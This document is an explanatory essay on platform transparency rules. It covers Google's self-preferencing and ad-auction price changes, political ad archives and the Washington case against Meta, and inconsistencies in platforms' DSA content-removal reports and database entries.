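The first concerned comparison shopping sites, which let people compare a product's price at different shops. These sites depend on search engines for visitors, and Google runs a competing service. After rivals complained, the Commission opened an investigation in 2010. It obtained 5.2 terabytes of search results from about 1.7 billion searches, along with internal documents and traffic records.

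In 2017 the Commission concluded that Google had systematically placed its own service at or near the top of the page, while pushing rivals down with algorithms that did not apply to its own service. On average, the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page of results, and the first result on page two gets only about 1% of clicks. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024.

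Google had announced Panda, one of the algorithms involved, in 2011 as a way to demote low-quality sites. A shopping site could learn from this that Google might rank it lower for copying content from elsewhere, and it could see its own traffic fall. But it could not find out how often its rivals were demoted across more than a billion searches, or whether Google applied the same test to its own service.

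The Platform-to-Business Regulation now requires search engines to describe any preferential treatment of their own services. Such a description would have filled part of the gap if Google had written it candidly. But Google maintained throughout the case that it was simply improving its results, and a company that believes this is unlikely to write that it favors its own service.

The argument about self-preferencing has continued under the DMA. In March 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Google Search still favours Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results over competing services. The case remained open when officials wrote the staff document. The same document records complaints about Amazon's "buy box", the panel that determines which seller gets the sale when several offer the same product. Amazon says its ranking does not depend on whether the seller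 is Amazon or another company. Trade associations want criteria that outsiders can audit, because they currently cannot verify Amazon's claim.

### How Google raised the price of search ads

The second case, which the US Justice Department and a group of states brought in 2020, concerned Google's dominance of search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads, the ads that resemble ordinary results. Much of the evidence on advertising concerned an auction that advertisers bid in every day without seeing how it works.

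In simplified form, Google scores each ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the chance that a user will click. The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough per click to stay ahead of the runner-up. In an invented example with two shoe shops, Shop A bids $3.00 and has a 10% chance of a click, so it scores 0.30. Shop B bids $2.50 and has an 8% chance, so it scores 0.20. Shop A wins and pays $2.00 a click, because a $2.00 bid with a 10% chance of a click would match Shop B's score.

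Now suppose Google raises Shop B's score from 0.20 to 0.25. Shop A still wins, but it pays $2.50, even though neither shop has changed its bid or its ad. Shop A sees only a higher bill, which could also have resulted from a higher bid by Shop B.

Slides that the US Department of Justice (2023) used at trial show that Google inflated the runner-up's score in its ad auctions so that the winner paid more. They also show that Google sometimes swapped the top two ads, so an advertiser could lose despite having the better score. Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's ads business, testified that the company had raised prices by about 5%, and for some searches by as much as 10%, usually without telling advertisers.

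The measure that Google did give advertisers was not much help. It graded their keywords with a Quality Score from 1 to 10, but according to the same slides, which are one side's exhibit, this was a coarse average that Google did not use in any individual auction. The slides illustrate how a company can explain one score in detail while using a different one to set the price.

Judge Mehta wrote that Google raised prices through "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks to its ad auctions" (quoted in AdExchanger's *Noteworthy Nuggets From The 286-Page Search Antitrust Ruling Against Google*). Google argued that advertisers were getting better ads for their money. Mehta found that Google could raise prices without fear of losing advertisers.

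PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* reports that, in Google's own surveys, advertisers noticed the rising prices but did not realize that Google was behind them. This is an easy mistake to make in an auction, where a higher price looks like the result of competitors' bids. The DMA's price reports would not correct it, because they would tell Shop A that it had paid $2.50, which it already knew.

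### The order to disclose auction changes

In September 2025 Mehta decided what Google must do about its monopolies. He agreed with the plaintiffs that Google should publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions, but refused their request to make it give advertisers more detailed data on individual searches.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on 5 December, sets out a procedure for this. Google must periodically report certain changes to its text ad auction to the plaintiffs and to a Technical Committee of outside experts. For each change, it must either show what it has told the public or explain why the public need not know. The plaintiffs can challenge a disclosure they consider inadequate.

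Having the committee read the disclosure first is a sensible way to handle trade secrets. Google can give the experts details that it would not want competitors or spammers to have, and the experts can judge whether the public version is fair.

The order also has some weak points. Google must disclose any change that results from an experiment, but it need not report the experiment itself. It generally runs experiments on a fraction of its traffic, but the section doesn't limit how long they may last or how many advertisers they may affect. The section also leaves open which changes count and how often Google must report, which the plaintiffs must address in a proposal written with the committee's advice. Most importantly for advertisers, it doesn't say whether Google must estimate a change's effect on prices. Without an estimate, Google could truthfully describe a change that adds 10% to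 an advertiser's bill as "We have updated how we calculate ad quality".

Those details have been slow to arrive. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 May, shows that the auction proposal had not yet gone to the court. The first three committee members had started full work only on 30 March, after more than two months of contract negotiations. They could not examine Google's algorithms until they had signed a separate source code agreement, and Google had produced its first draft of that agreement in mid-April. Google had also left the committee's initial questions about data security unanswered for more than a month.

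The court expected the first year to be spent on preparation, so it set a six-year term for the judgment. Courthouse News describes a dispute over confidential information that Google's competitors give the committee. Google wants to see some of it so that it can respond, but the rival search engine DuckDuckGo fears that this would expose its business plans. An August 2026 status report, published by the US Department of Justice, shows the two sides still negotiating the terms for committee staff, including who would cover their legal costs.

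In a later dispute, Google told the court that enforcers' proposed measures go beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Google has also asked the appeals court to throw out the whole verdict, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. The government has also appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides requested a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026. If Google wins outright, the duty to disclose auction changes will end with the rest of the judgment.

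*Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that Google could comply formally while the remedies achieve little. Contributors to the blueprint include employees of DuckDuckGo and the advertising company adMarketplace, both of which would gain from strict enforcement. The warning still seems fair, given how much the judgment leaves open.

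### Customers with nowhere else to go

Suppose Google does announce that a change to its auction will raise prices by 5%. An advertiser could move some of its budget to Microsoft, the only other supplier of general search text ads in the United States, according to Mehta's remedies opinion (reprinted in edited form in Picker, *Antitrust*, 2025). But most people search on Google, so an advertiser that leaves loses most of its audience.

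Google's ad exchange, AdX, is a fair test of what happens when customers know the price. AdX kept about 20% of what advertisers paid for space on publishers' websites. Publishers complained about the fee for years but mostly stayed, because AdX brought them advertisers they could not reach elsewhere. In April 2025 another federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for ad exchanges and for the software publishers use to manage their ads. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology that September.

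In a lawsuit led by Texas, Google acknowledged that it had not told publishers how Project Bernanke worked. This program used data from past auctions to help advertisers who bought through Google win more often. Publishers did know about Google's fee, but they could do nothing about it.

Brinkema declined to make Google sell AdX and chose rules on its conduct instead (Goodwin, 2026, *Google avoids AdX breakup in ad tech antitrust case*). *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) argues that both US judges found that Google broke the law and then left it with the means of doing so. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs supporting the government. In October, the Justice Department and Google still disagreed over the deadline for opening AdX to rivals, access to data and the powers of the monitor who would check compliance (Rijo,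 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*).

Explaining rankings also helps business customers less when they cannot easily leave the platform. A hotel that learns that commission affects its rank can pay more and move up, but if every hotel in town does the same, their ranks don't change and the booking site collects more money. Advice on writing better listings is less self-defeating, because shoppers benefit from clear photographs and accurate descriptions even if every business follows it and no rank changes.

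The DMA also requires gatekeepers to give certain business users, including app developers and publishers, a way to settle disputes over their terms of access. According to the staff document, few have used it. A firm that depends on a platform may be reluctant to challenge it. In the US search case, the plaintiffs asked for a general ban on retaliation, but Judge Mehta found their wording too vague to enforce.

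There is still a case for telling captive customers about price changes. Mehta found that the only apparent limits on Google's pricing were bad publicity and the risk of an outcry from advertisers. Advertisers who blamed each other for rising prices had no reason to protest against Google. If Google had to announce each increase, it might make fewer or smaller ones. This is a guess, because the duty had not begun to operate when the plaintiffs last reported, and the AdX fee is a reason not to expect too much. Proposals to put platforms' operating figures in securities filings would also inform investors, though they may welcome price increases.

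Lawsuits have given business customers more leverage than published explanations have. Gannett, the Daily Mail and a class of website publishers are suing Google over its advertising technology. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that the plaintiffs cited the strength of the government's victory in opposing Google's request to pause the trial. In November 2025, fifteen years after the Commission opened its shopping investigation, a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million to Idealo, a German price comparison site, over the conduct in that case. Google said it would appeal.

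## Public archives of advertisements

An advertising archive is a searchable public record of the ads a service has shown, usually with who paid for each one, when it ran and roughly how many people saw it. Anyone can use it, whereas the DMA's price reports cover only an advertiser's own ads and go only to that advertiser. When a candidate buys a page in a newspaper, her opponents and the press can read it. But on Facebook she can pay to reach only women over 50 in three towns, and without an archive nobody else may ever learn what she told them.

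### Archives without a federal law

In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that a Russian operation had bought about 3,000 ads, for roughly $100,000, around the 2016 US election. A month later three US senators introduced the Honest Ads Act, which would have required large platforms to keep a public file of political ads listing each ad's buyer, price and intended audience. Facebook endorsed the bill in April 2018, but Congress never passed it. Facebook opened its own archive of US political ads in May 2018, and Google followed in August.

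The companies' motives are disputed. Meta's *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026), a filing at the US Supreme Court, calls the archive voluntary. The lead opinion in the Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) says Meta created it to comply with disclosure laws in several jurisdictions. Both accounts are partly right. No federal law required the archive, but Congress was threatening to pass one and some states already had their own. Without a federal law, Facebook could largely decide which ads counted as political and how much to reveal about them. For example, it gave ranges for spending and views instead of exact figures.

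### How many political ads Facebook missed

Facebook's political archive can be complete only if Facebook knows which ads are political. Facebook relies mainly on advertisers to identify them. Advertisers must confirm their identity, declare each political ad and state who paid. Facebook checks the remaining ads mostly with software. If Facebook finds an undeclared political ad already running, it takes the ad down and archives it with a note that it ran without a disclaimer, so the public never learns who paid. An ad that Facebook misses disappears from public view as soon as it stops running.

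*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) measured how well this worked. From July 2020 to February 2021, the researchers tried to download every active ad, political or not, each day from pages that had run at least one known political ad. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages. Advertisers or Facebook had marked 4.2 million of these ads as political. The researchers checked each ad again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had acted on it.

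The researchers counted the missed ads using Facebook's rule that politicians, parties and similar advertisers must declare every ad they run, whatever it says. They identified these advertisers from election registers, published lists and the categories that pages had chosen for themselves. They found 116,963 undeclared ads that Facebook had missed. Facebook had caught 6,010, or 4.9% of all these advertisers' undeclared ads.

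Facebook also flagged many ads that were not political. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes one from a Ford dealer in Las Vegas inviting people to look at its new models. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 300 US ads that Facebook had marked as undeclared political ads. They judged that 55% were not political under Facebook's own definition and 22% clearly were. They could not agree on the other 23%, mostly because they could not tell whether an ad about a social issue was trying to influence opinion. The definition is too vague for better software to settle those cases.

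The archive was more complete than these error rates suggest, because political advertisers declared most of their ads themselves. The missed ads were 4.5% of their total worldwide and less than 1% in the US, but between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. A journalist covering a US presidential campaign could therefore rely on the archive far more than one covering Malaysian politics. Where the archive was nearly complete, this was mainly due to advertisers' own declarations.

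The study may be unfair to Facebook because it excludes ads that Facebook blocked before they ran. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the US before the 2020 election because the advertisers had not completed its authorization process. But the study also leaves out pages that never declared a political ad and were never caught running one, which makes Facebook look better. The data are almost six years old, and Facebook may have improved since.

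Being caught had little effect on the 75 pages with the most detected ads. All of them kept advertising, and 48 declared almost no ads as political. In a later article, Le Pochat and Edelson argue for making every online ad public. Such an archive would include political ads that nobody had labeled.

### Washington State's case against Meta

Washington State's rules cover only political ads but require more detail about them. The state's campaign finance law dates from 1972, and in 2018 the state made online platforms subject to the law's duties for companies that sell political advertising. A platform must let anyone inspect the payer's name and address, the exact cost, the method of payment, the audience targeted and reached, and the number of times the ad appeared. The rules now also cover any AI tools the platform supplied for making synthetic media. Meta's archive contains much of this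 information but leaves out the address, the exact cost, the payment details, the targeted audience and the exact number of views.

In December 2018 Meta, then called Facebook, received a $200,000 penalty for failing to answer two requests for records in full. It soon announced that it would stop accepting ads about Washington State's candidates, elections or ballot initiatives, but such ads kept appearing. Three people, including the journalist Eli Sanders, later made 12 requests, and Meta's answers were incomplete. The state's attorney general sued in April 2020. Meta does not dispute that its answers broke the law.

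In 2022 the trial court counted 822 violations, one for each ad in each request. Meta said there were only 411 different ads, each counted twice. The court imposed the maximum of $10,000 per violation and tripled it to a total of $24.66 million because Meta had broken the law intentionally. Legal costs, also tripled, added $10.5 million. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission, the state's campaign finance regulator, believes the penalty is the largest of its kind in US history (*Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook*, 2026).

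An appeals court upheld the judgment in December 2024. In June 2026 the state's supreme court split into three groups of three justices. Two of the groups agreed that the law, as applied to Meta, did not violate the First Amendment. One group would have upheld the full penalty, another would have counted each ad only once when calculating it, and the third considered it unconstitutionally excessive. The whole penalty stands because no majority favored any change.

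In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed on 13 November, Meta asks the US Supreme Court to hear the case. Meta argues that the duties make it "financially irrational" to carry political ads. It also cites a 2019 federal appeals ruling against a similar Maryland law, although the challengers were newspapers. In the meantime, a Washington judge has paused an order requiring Meta to comply fully, as Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid* reports.

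Meta says public demand for the required information is "virtually nonexistent," because only three people requested it from 2018 to 2021. This is weak evidence. Facebook has said more than two million people visit its archive every month, so there is plenty of interest when the information is easy to look at. Mortgage lending data also had few direct users, but some of them achieved a lot with it.

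Meta's complaint about having two business days to answer each request isn't very convincing either, because the state's rules let a platform publish the records online instead, and Meta already has a website that contains most of them. Its argument about the difficulty of finding the ads is stronger. To publish complete records, Meta would have to identify every political ad aimed at Washington, including undeclared ads for obscure local races. It did this badly in 2020, and a fine of up to $30,000 for each missed ad would be a serious risk. The three dissenting justices wanted the trial court to establish how heavy the burden is, which no court has yet done.

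### An archive of every ad

Since August 2023, Article 39 of the EU's DSA has required very large platforms and search engines to archive all the ads they show in the EU, which avoids the problem of defining a political ad. Users must be able to search by several criteria at once, and researchers must be able to query the archive with their own software.

| | Facebook's political archive | Washington State's rules | DSA Article 39 |
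|---|---|---|---|
| Ads covered | Social issues, elections and politics | Political ads aimed at the state | All ads |
| Payer | Name, if declared | Name and address | Name |
| Price | A range | Exact cost and payment method | Not required |
| Audience | Ranges for reach and views | People targeted and reached, number of views | Main targeting criteria, people reached by country |
| How long records last | 7 years | 5 years | Until 1 year after the ad last ran |

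The EU's approach also has drawbacks. Without prices, a reader can see that a party ran 400 ads but not whether it spent €4,000 or €4 million. And because of the one-year limit, researchers cannot compare one election with the next unless they have saved the records.

In April 2024 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Finnish research company CheckFirst published tests of the early advertisement archives of 11 large companies. They found that none fully met researchers' needs, and they rated X's the worst.

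NetLab UFRJ, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, also found serious faults in ad archives in 2025. X's archive let users search only by advertiser, and its export feature returned no data for any query the group tried. Snapchat's archive produced errors or no results. Meta's was among the better ones, and in the EU its software interface covered all ads, not only political ones. The group also credits EU rules with improving access in the UK, where Meta and TikTok have extended some of the same features although the law doesn't require it.

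Google's archive worked, but users could search it only by advertiser, not by the words in an ad. They could check a known company's ads, but to find fake investment ads that use a celebrity's face, they would first need to know the scammer's name, so even a complete archive can be almost useless for finding harmful ads.

In May 2025 the Commission raised similar concerns about TikTok. Its preliminary view was that TikTok's archive lacked the necessary information about the ads' content, the users they targeted and who paid for them, and could not be searched comprehensively, as The Brussels Times' *TikTok's ad register not transparent, says European Commission* reports. TikTok settled the case that December by making binding commitments, listed in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*. TikTok will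 show each ad as it appeared to users, with its links, and update the archive within 24 hours. It will also disclose advertisers' targeting criteria and the age group, gender and country of the people reached, and add search filters.

TikTok paid no fine. It got two to 12 months to make each change, according to MediaPost. The commitments bind it for five years, as MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026) notes.

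### The decision against X

On the day it accepted TikTok's commitments, 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million. This was the first fine under the DSA and followed a two-year investigation. A senior EU official explained the contrast by saying that the Commission's main goal was to see platforms comply, not to impose fines at all costs, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on transparency of its advertising repository*. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission hits Elon Musk’s social network X with €120 million fine*, gives the amount for each of X's three breaches:

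| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| Selling a "verified" blue checkmark without meaningfully checking who the buyer was | €45 million |
| Obstructing researchers' access to public data | €40 million |
| Keeping an inadequate advertising archive | €35 million |

The Commission found that X's archive lacked information about ads and who had paid for them, and that delays made it harder to use. The total fine was well below the DSA's maximum.

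None of the three breaches concerned which posts X allows, although US Vice President JD Vance had attacked the decision before the announcement, saying that X faced a fine for "not engaging in censorship." The Commission's separate investigation of X's handling of illegal content had not finished by July 2026.

X and its owner, Elon Musk, challenged the fine at the EU's General Court in February 2026. X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial" and alleged serious procedural errors and violations of its right to defend itself, according to The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine*. The Commission said it would defend its decision.

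X still had to fix the problems despite its appeal. It had 60 working days to explain how it would end the deceptive use of checkmarks and 90 to submit a plan for the other two breaches, and it could face further penalties if the violations continued (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). By July, X had changed the checkmark's label from "verified" to "premium" (BSS, 2026, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*).

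In its plan, X promised that the archive would respond faster, give more information about each ad and allow access through software. Users will be able to filter ads by content and targeting, and see the results on the archive's page, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. X also promised eligible researchers free access to public data and quicker decisions on their applications.

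In June 2026 the Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, judged the changes only partly adequate and the plan as a whole insufficient, because of weaknesses in how X proposed to have the changes audited. The Commission still accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

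The deadline therefore falls in January 2027, more than three years after the Commission opened its case. Many elections took place in the EU during that time, and X's archive was little help to anyone studying the ads. An archive is most useful while a campaign is still running, but the Commission may well need years to build a case that can survive an appeal.

### What people have found in the archives

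Journalists have used the archives to catch ads that break a platform's own rules. In March 2020 Judd Legum's newsletter *Popular Information* reported on Facebook ads from Donald Trump's campaign that invited people to fill in an official-looking "census" but linked to a campaign survey. The real census was about to start. Facebook removed the ads after the report. The archive led to a quick change in this case because Facebook already had a rule against misleading people about the census and the story was embarrassing.

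Archives that cover all ads have made larger investigations possible. In April 2024 AI Forensics, a European research group, described a pro-Russian propaganda campaign on Facebook that had reached 38 million accounts in France and Germany. Most of its ads had no political label when they ran, so Facebook's older archive would not have kept them. Two weeks later the Commission opened proceedings against Meta, partly over deceptive advertising and disinformation.

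Regulators also search the archives, and Meta has tailored its removal of scam ads to their likely searches, according to internal company documents reported by Reuters in December 2025. In 2024, Meta feared that Japan would make it verify all its advertisers. Its staff worked out which celebrity names and other keywords Japanese regulators were likely to search for, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads they found. The aim stated in the documents was to make such ads harder for regulators, investigators and journalists to find. Reuters reported that Meta later used the tactic in other countries.

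Meta replied that deleting a scam ad from the archive also removes it from its services, so the searches did reduce the number of scams. That is probably true, but Meta was also choosing which scams to remove based on what a regulator would see. A regulator who repeated its usual searches would then find few scams and might conclude that Meta had fixed a problem that was still widespread among ads those searches missed. Regulators could guard against this by checking a random sample of all ads instead of searching for predictable words, which requires an archive that lets them download ads in bulk.

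### Companies that stop selling political ads

Several companies have responded to disclosure laws by refusing political ads. Google and Yahoo, like Meta, banned them in Washington State. A Canadian law of 2018 required platforms to keep a registry of election ads and to add each ad the day it appeared. Google said its automated ad system could not do this and stopped taking such ads before Canada's 2019 election. Facebook built a registry and kept selling election ads, which suggests that complying was possible, though it may not have been worth the expense for Google. Google also stopped taking political ads in Brazil in 2024, after the country's electoral court introduced new rules.

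The largest withdrawal came in October 2025, when an EU regulation on political advertising took full effect and both Google and Meta stopped selling political ads throughout the EU. Disclosure was one reason, but the regulation also restricts the use of personal data to target political ads, and both companies complained about legal uncertainty.

A withdrawal stops voters from seeing political ads from unknown payers, but the disclosure laws were meant to show voters who was paying, not to end the ads. Meta argues that bans help incumbents and rich campaigns, which can afford television. The argument is self-serving, since Meta chose to impose the bans, but plausible, because a candidate for a local council can buy a useful number of Facebook ads for very little money.

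Bans also leave some political ads running. Facebook temporarily banned political ads in the US after the November 2020 election. Le Pochat and colleagues found 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads and then ran 71,426 undeclared ones. A platform enforces a ban with the same unreliable detection it uses for disclosure, but an advertiser that declares its ad under a ban cannot run it. This discourages the declarations that had made the US archive nearly complete.

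How much the public loses depends on what other records exist. In the EU, the DSA still requires Google and Meta to archive all ads, including undeclared political ones, so researchers can find those ads for at least a year if they recognize them as political. Brazil does not require platforms to archive all ads, and NetLab UFRJ reports that political ads continue to circulate there without oversight. In that situation, a disclosure law can leave voters knowing less about political advertising than before it passed.

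## Reports on the removal of online content

Unlike ads in an advertising archive, posts that a platform has removed are usually no longer visible to the public. Transparency duties on removals therefore mostly produce counts: how many posts and accounts a company acted on, for what reasons, and how often it reversed its decisions. Outsiders can rarely check these counts, and companies have had a lot of freedom in deciding what to count.

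### Voluntary reports

Google published the first report on content removal in 2010, and Twitter followed in 2012. Both companies reported on governments' demands to take content down. More companies joined after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about US surveillance, which gave them good reason to show customers how they handled government demands. Around 2018, the largest platforms also began publishing figures on posts they removed under their own rules.

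*How transparent are transparency reports?* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2023) compared 13 reports from ten large companies against the Santa Clara Principles, a list of disclosures that academics and human rights groups had recommended. It used the latest reports available in late 2021 and checked newer ones in 2022. None of the reports included every recommended disclosure.

| What the principles ask for | Reports that gave it in full |
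|---|---|
| Posts and accounts the company acted on by itself, by country | Snapchat |
| Number of appeals, and how many succeeded | None |
| Number of government demands, by country | All but Twitch (Amazon only for user data) |
| Which government body made each demand | Google |
| User complaints that came from bots | None |

Apple and Amazon published nothing about content they had removed on their own initiative. Companies were much more open about governments' conduct than about their own, as one would expect when each company chooses what to publish.

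Even a fairly detailed report leaves out a lot. Thompson (2026), in *The Corporate Case for Platform Transparency*, cites Meta's figures for the second quarter of 2025, when it removed 21 million posts for nudity and sexual content. Meta later restored 1.88 million of them, or roughly one in eleven, including 879,000 after a user appealed. Readers can't tell from these figures how many other removals were wrong and went unchallenged, or how many posts Meta should have removed and didn't.

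### Facebook's complaint form

Germany made reports compulsory with its Network Enforcement Act of 2017. Social networks with at least two million users in the country had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and usually had a week for less obvious cases. A network that received more than 100 complaints a year had to report every six months on how many it had received and what it had done about them.

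In the first half of 2018, Twitter reported about 265,000 complaints and YouTube about 215,000. Facebook, which had far more German users than Twitter, reported 886.

The difference came largely from where each platform put its complaint form. Twitter and YouTube let users complain under the new law from the ordinary menu for reporting a post, while Facebook used a separate form that users had to find elsewhere on the site. Most people who saw an illegal post on Facebook pressed the usual "report" button. Facebook treated these reports as complaints under its own rules and left them out of its count. Someone who read only the totals might have concluded that Facebook had hardly any illegal content.

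In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report. The office said that Facebook had counted only part of the complaints about illegal content and that its complaint form was too hard to find. Facebook replied that its report complied with the law and that the law was unclear. It appealed at first but eventually paid.

Facebook had a point about the law's lack of clarity, because the number of complaints depended on the design of the complaint form, which the law largely left to the company. In 2021 Germany amended the law to require that users be able to complain directly from the post. The DSA replaced most of the law in 2024.

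### A database of removals

The DSA requires a platform to give a *statement of reasons* to a user whose content or account it restricts. The statement must explain what the platform did, which law or rule it relied on, whether software made the decision, and how the user can challenge it. The duty covers suspended accounts, lost advertising income and reduced visibility as well as deleted posts.

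Platforms must also send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The largest platforms began doing this in September 2023, and all but the smallest had to join in February 2024. By March 2025 the database held more than nine billion entries. The public entries record the type of content and the reason for the decision, but not the post itself. A researcher can therefore count how many posts TikTok removed as hate speech without being able to judge whether they were hateful.

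Separately, platforms must publish regular reports with totals, and very large ones must do so twice a year. The early reports were hard to compare. *Is The Digital Services Act Truly A Transparency Machine?* (Zornetta, 2024) examined those of 19 large services and found that they measured their moderation software's mistakes in different ways. TikTok's "error rate" was the share of videos and ads it reinstated after an appeal. X gave the share of all suspensions it overturned, including those decided by humans. Google checked a sample. A platform that measures errors by successful appeals can report a lower rate just because fewer users appeal.

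The new duty even reduced disclosure in one area. Google and Meta had long published figures on government removal demands but reported none in their first DSA reports. Zornetta suspects that they had started to classify the demands differently.

The Commission introduced a standard template to make the reports comparable, and platforms had to use it for data from July 2025 onwards. The template sets common categories and a machine-readable format. The Commission also adjusted the database to match the template, so researchers could systematically check the reports against the database for the first time.

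### Implausible entries

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analyzed all 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. X's entries were the strangest. X said that 99.8% of the content it had acted on was "synthetic media", a category meant for things like AI-generated images, and that it had made every decision on the day the content appeared and without automation. Yet in its own report for a partly overlapping period, X attributed 37% of its actions on content and 74% of its actions on accounts to automation.

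Other platforms had milder versions of the same problem. Facebook reported that 94% of its removals were automatic, but it marked none of its database entries as fully automated. Meta may have reasoned that a removal isn't fully automated if humans check the software's general accuracy, even though no human looks at the individual post. Snapchat recorded hundreds of complaints from "trusted flaggers", organizations that national regulators appoint to report illegal content, before any regulator had appointed one. Snapchat had an internal program with the same name, so Trujillo and colleagues regard this as an honest mistake.

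Platforms also omitted optional information. None of the eight stated the language of the content, although they need to know it to moderate and to sell ads. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) studied 131 million entries from a wider range of services and also found inconsistencies. It concluded that a database of companies' own statements needs other checks and firm enforcement.

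The new template has not solved this. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' first standardized reports with their 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their own rules. These actions make up most moderation. The two columns should roughly match.

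| Platform | Database entries (millions) | Actions in the platform's own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| Snapchat | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.2 | 30.0 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| X | None | 20.9 |

For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the figures in the report and the database are within about 10% of each other, so consistent figures are evidently possible. For YouTube, the report lists more than 170 times as many actions as the database. The comparison can't show which figure is right, or whether the cause is an error, a different way of counting or a different reading of the law. It also can't reveal removals that a company left out of both sources.

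Some of the mistakes were trivial. TikTok used the country code for Ireland instead of the code for the Irish language, and YouTube supplied a link to a PDF instead of its user numbers. The Commission could catch such mistakes by checking each file with software before publication. The user numbers were harder to explain. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google mentioned the difficulty of recognizing one person on several devices, but its figures were for signed-in users.

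Companies also use the template to report how well their moderation software performs. Accuracy alone can mislead when few posts break the rules. If 100 of 10,000 posts do, software that flags nothing is 99% accurate because it is right about the other 9,900, but its *recall*, the share of rule-breaking posts it finds, is 0%. Facebook reported 100% accuracy after rounding, but only 52% recall. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for users' content, against almost 100% recall for ads. Readers of the report can't tell whether YouTube's software misses nearly everything or, as seems more likely, YouTube calculated the 0.15% figure in an unusual way.

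Late entries make the database less useful for following events as they happen. The DSA requires platforms to submit them "without undue delay". In the second half of 2025, X submitted nothing on 52 days, and its median delay was 31 days. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually submitted on the day of the decision.

### Comparing Facebook with X

For the second half of 2025, the database contains 184 million entries for Facebook, which has 262 million monthly EU users, and 0.22 million for X, which has 65 million. That is about 701 entries per 1,000 users for Facebook and about 3 for X. A journalist comparing these rates might conclude that Facebook moderates some 200 times as strictly as X.

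But the two companies are counting different things. Nearly all of Facebook's entries concern breaches of its own rules, while X has submitted entries only for illegal content that someone reported to it. The law requires entries for both, except for deceptive commercial content that spammers post in bulk. That exemption may explain many of X's missing entries, since 95% of the account actions in its 2023 report were for spam and manipulation. It wouldn't explain the missing entries for posts that X removed as abuse or violent speech.

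In the companies' own reports, which do cover breaches of their rules, Facebook has about 655 actions per 1,000 users and X about 322. The gap is a factor of two, compared with a factor of 200 in the previous comparison.

Even this may mean little, because platforms may count removals differently. About three quarters of Facebook's database entries concern whole accounts. A platform that deletes a spammer's account with 500 posts may count one action, while one that deletes the posts individually counts 500. A platform with more spam will also remove more, even if its rules are lax. To compare strictness, the journalist would need to know how each company treated similar posts, and neither the database nor the reports contain that information.

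### What the auditors caught

The DSA makes very large platforms pay for a yearly independent audit, which covers these reports and the companies' assessments of wider risks. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reviewed the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. Of the 17 services that had to submit entries to the database, ten passed the audit of that duty and five failed. The auditors of the other two, Facebook and Instagram, gave no verdict because the Commission was already investigating.

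Some auditors found errors. Zalando's auditor recalculated the company's figures from internal data and got different numbers from those it had published. Booking.com had failed to send some statements to either the users or the Commission. Because the Commission hadn't defined "undue delay", YouTube's audit used a four-day deadline, which 14% of entries missed. LinkedIn had no documented list of the steps behind its report, so its auditor couldn't verify the figures.

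X's auditor, however, gave it a pass on its database entries, even though X's own report contradicted them about automation. Both sources are public, so anyone could have found the contradiction by comparing them. Zornetta suspects that the auditor checked only whether X had submitted entries, not whether they were accurate or complete. Few of the other auditors systematically compared the reports with the database either.

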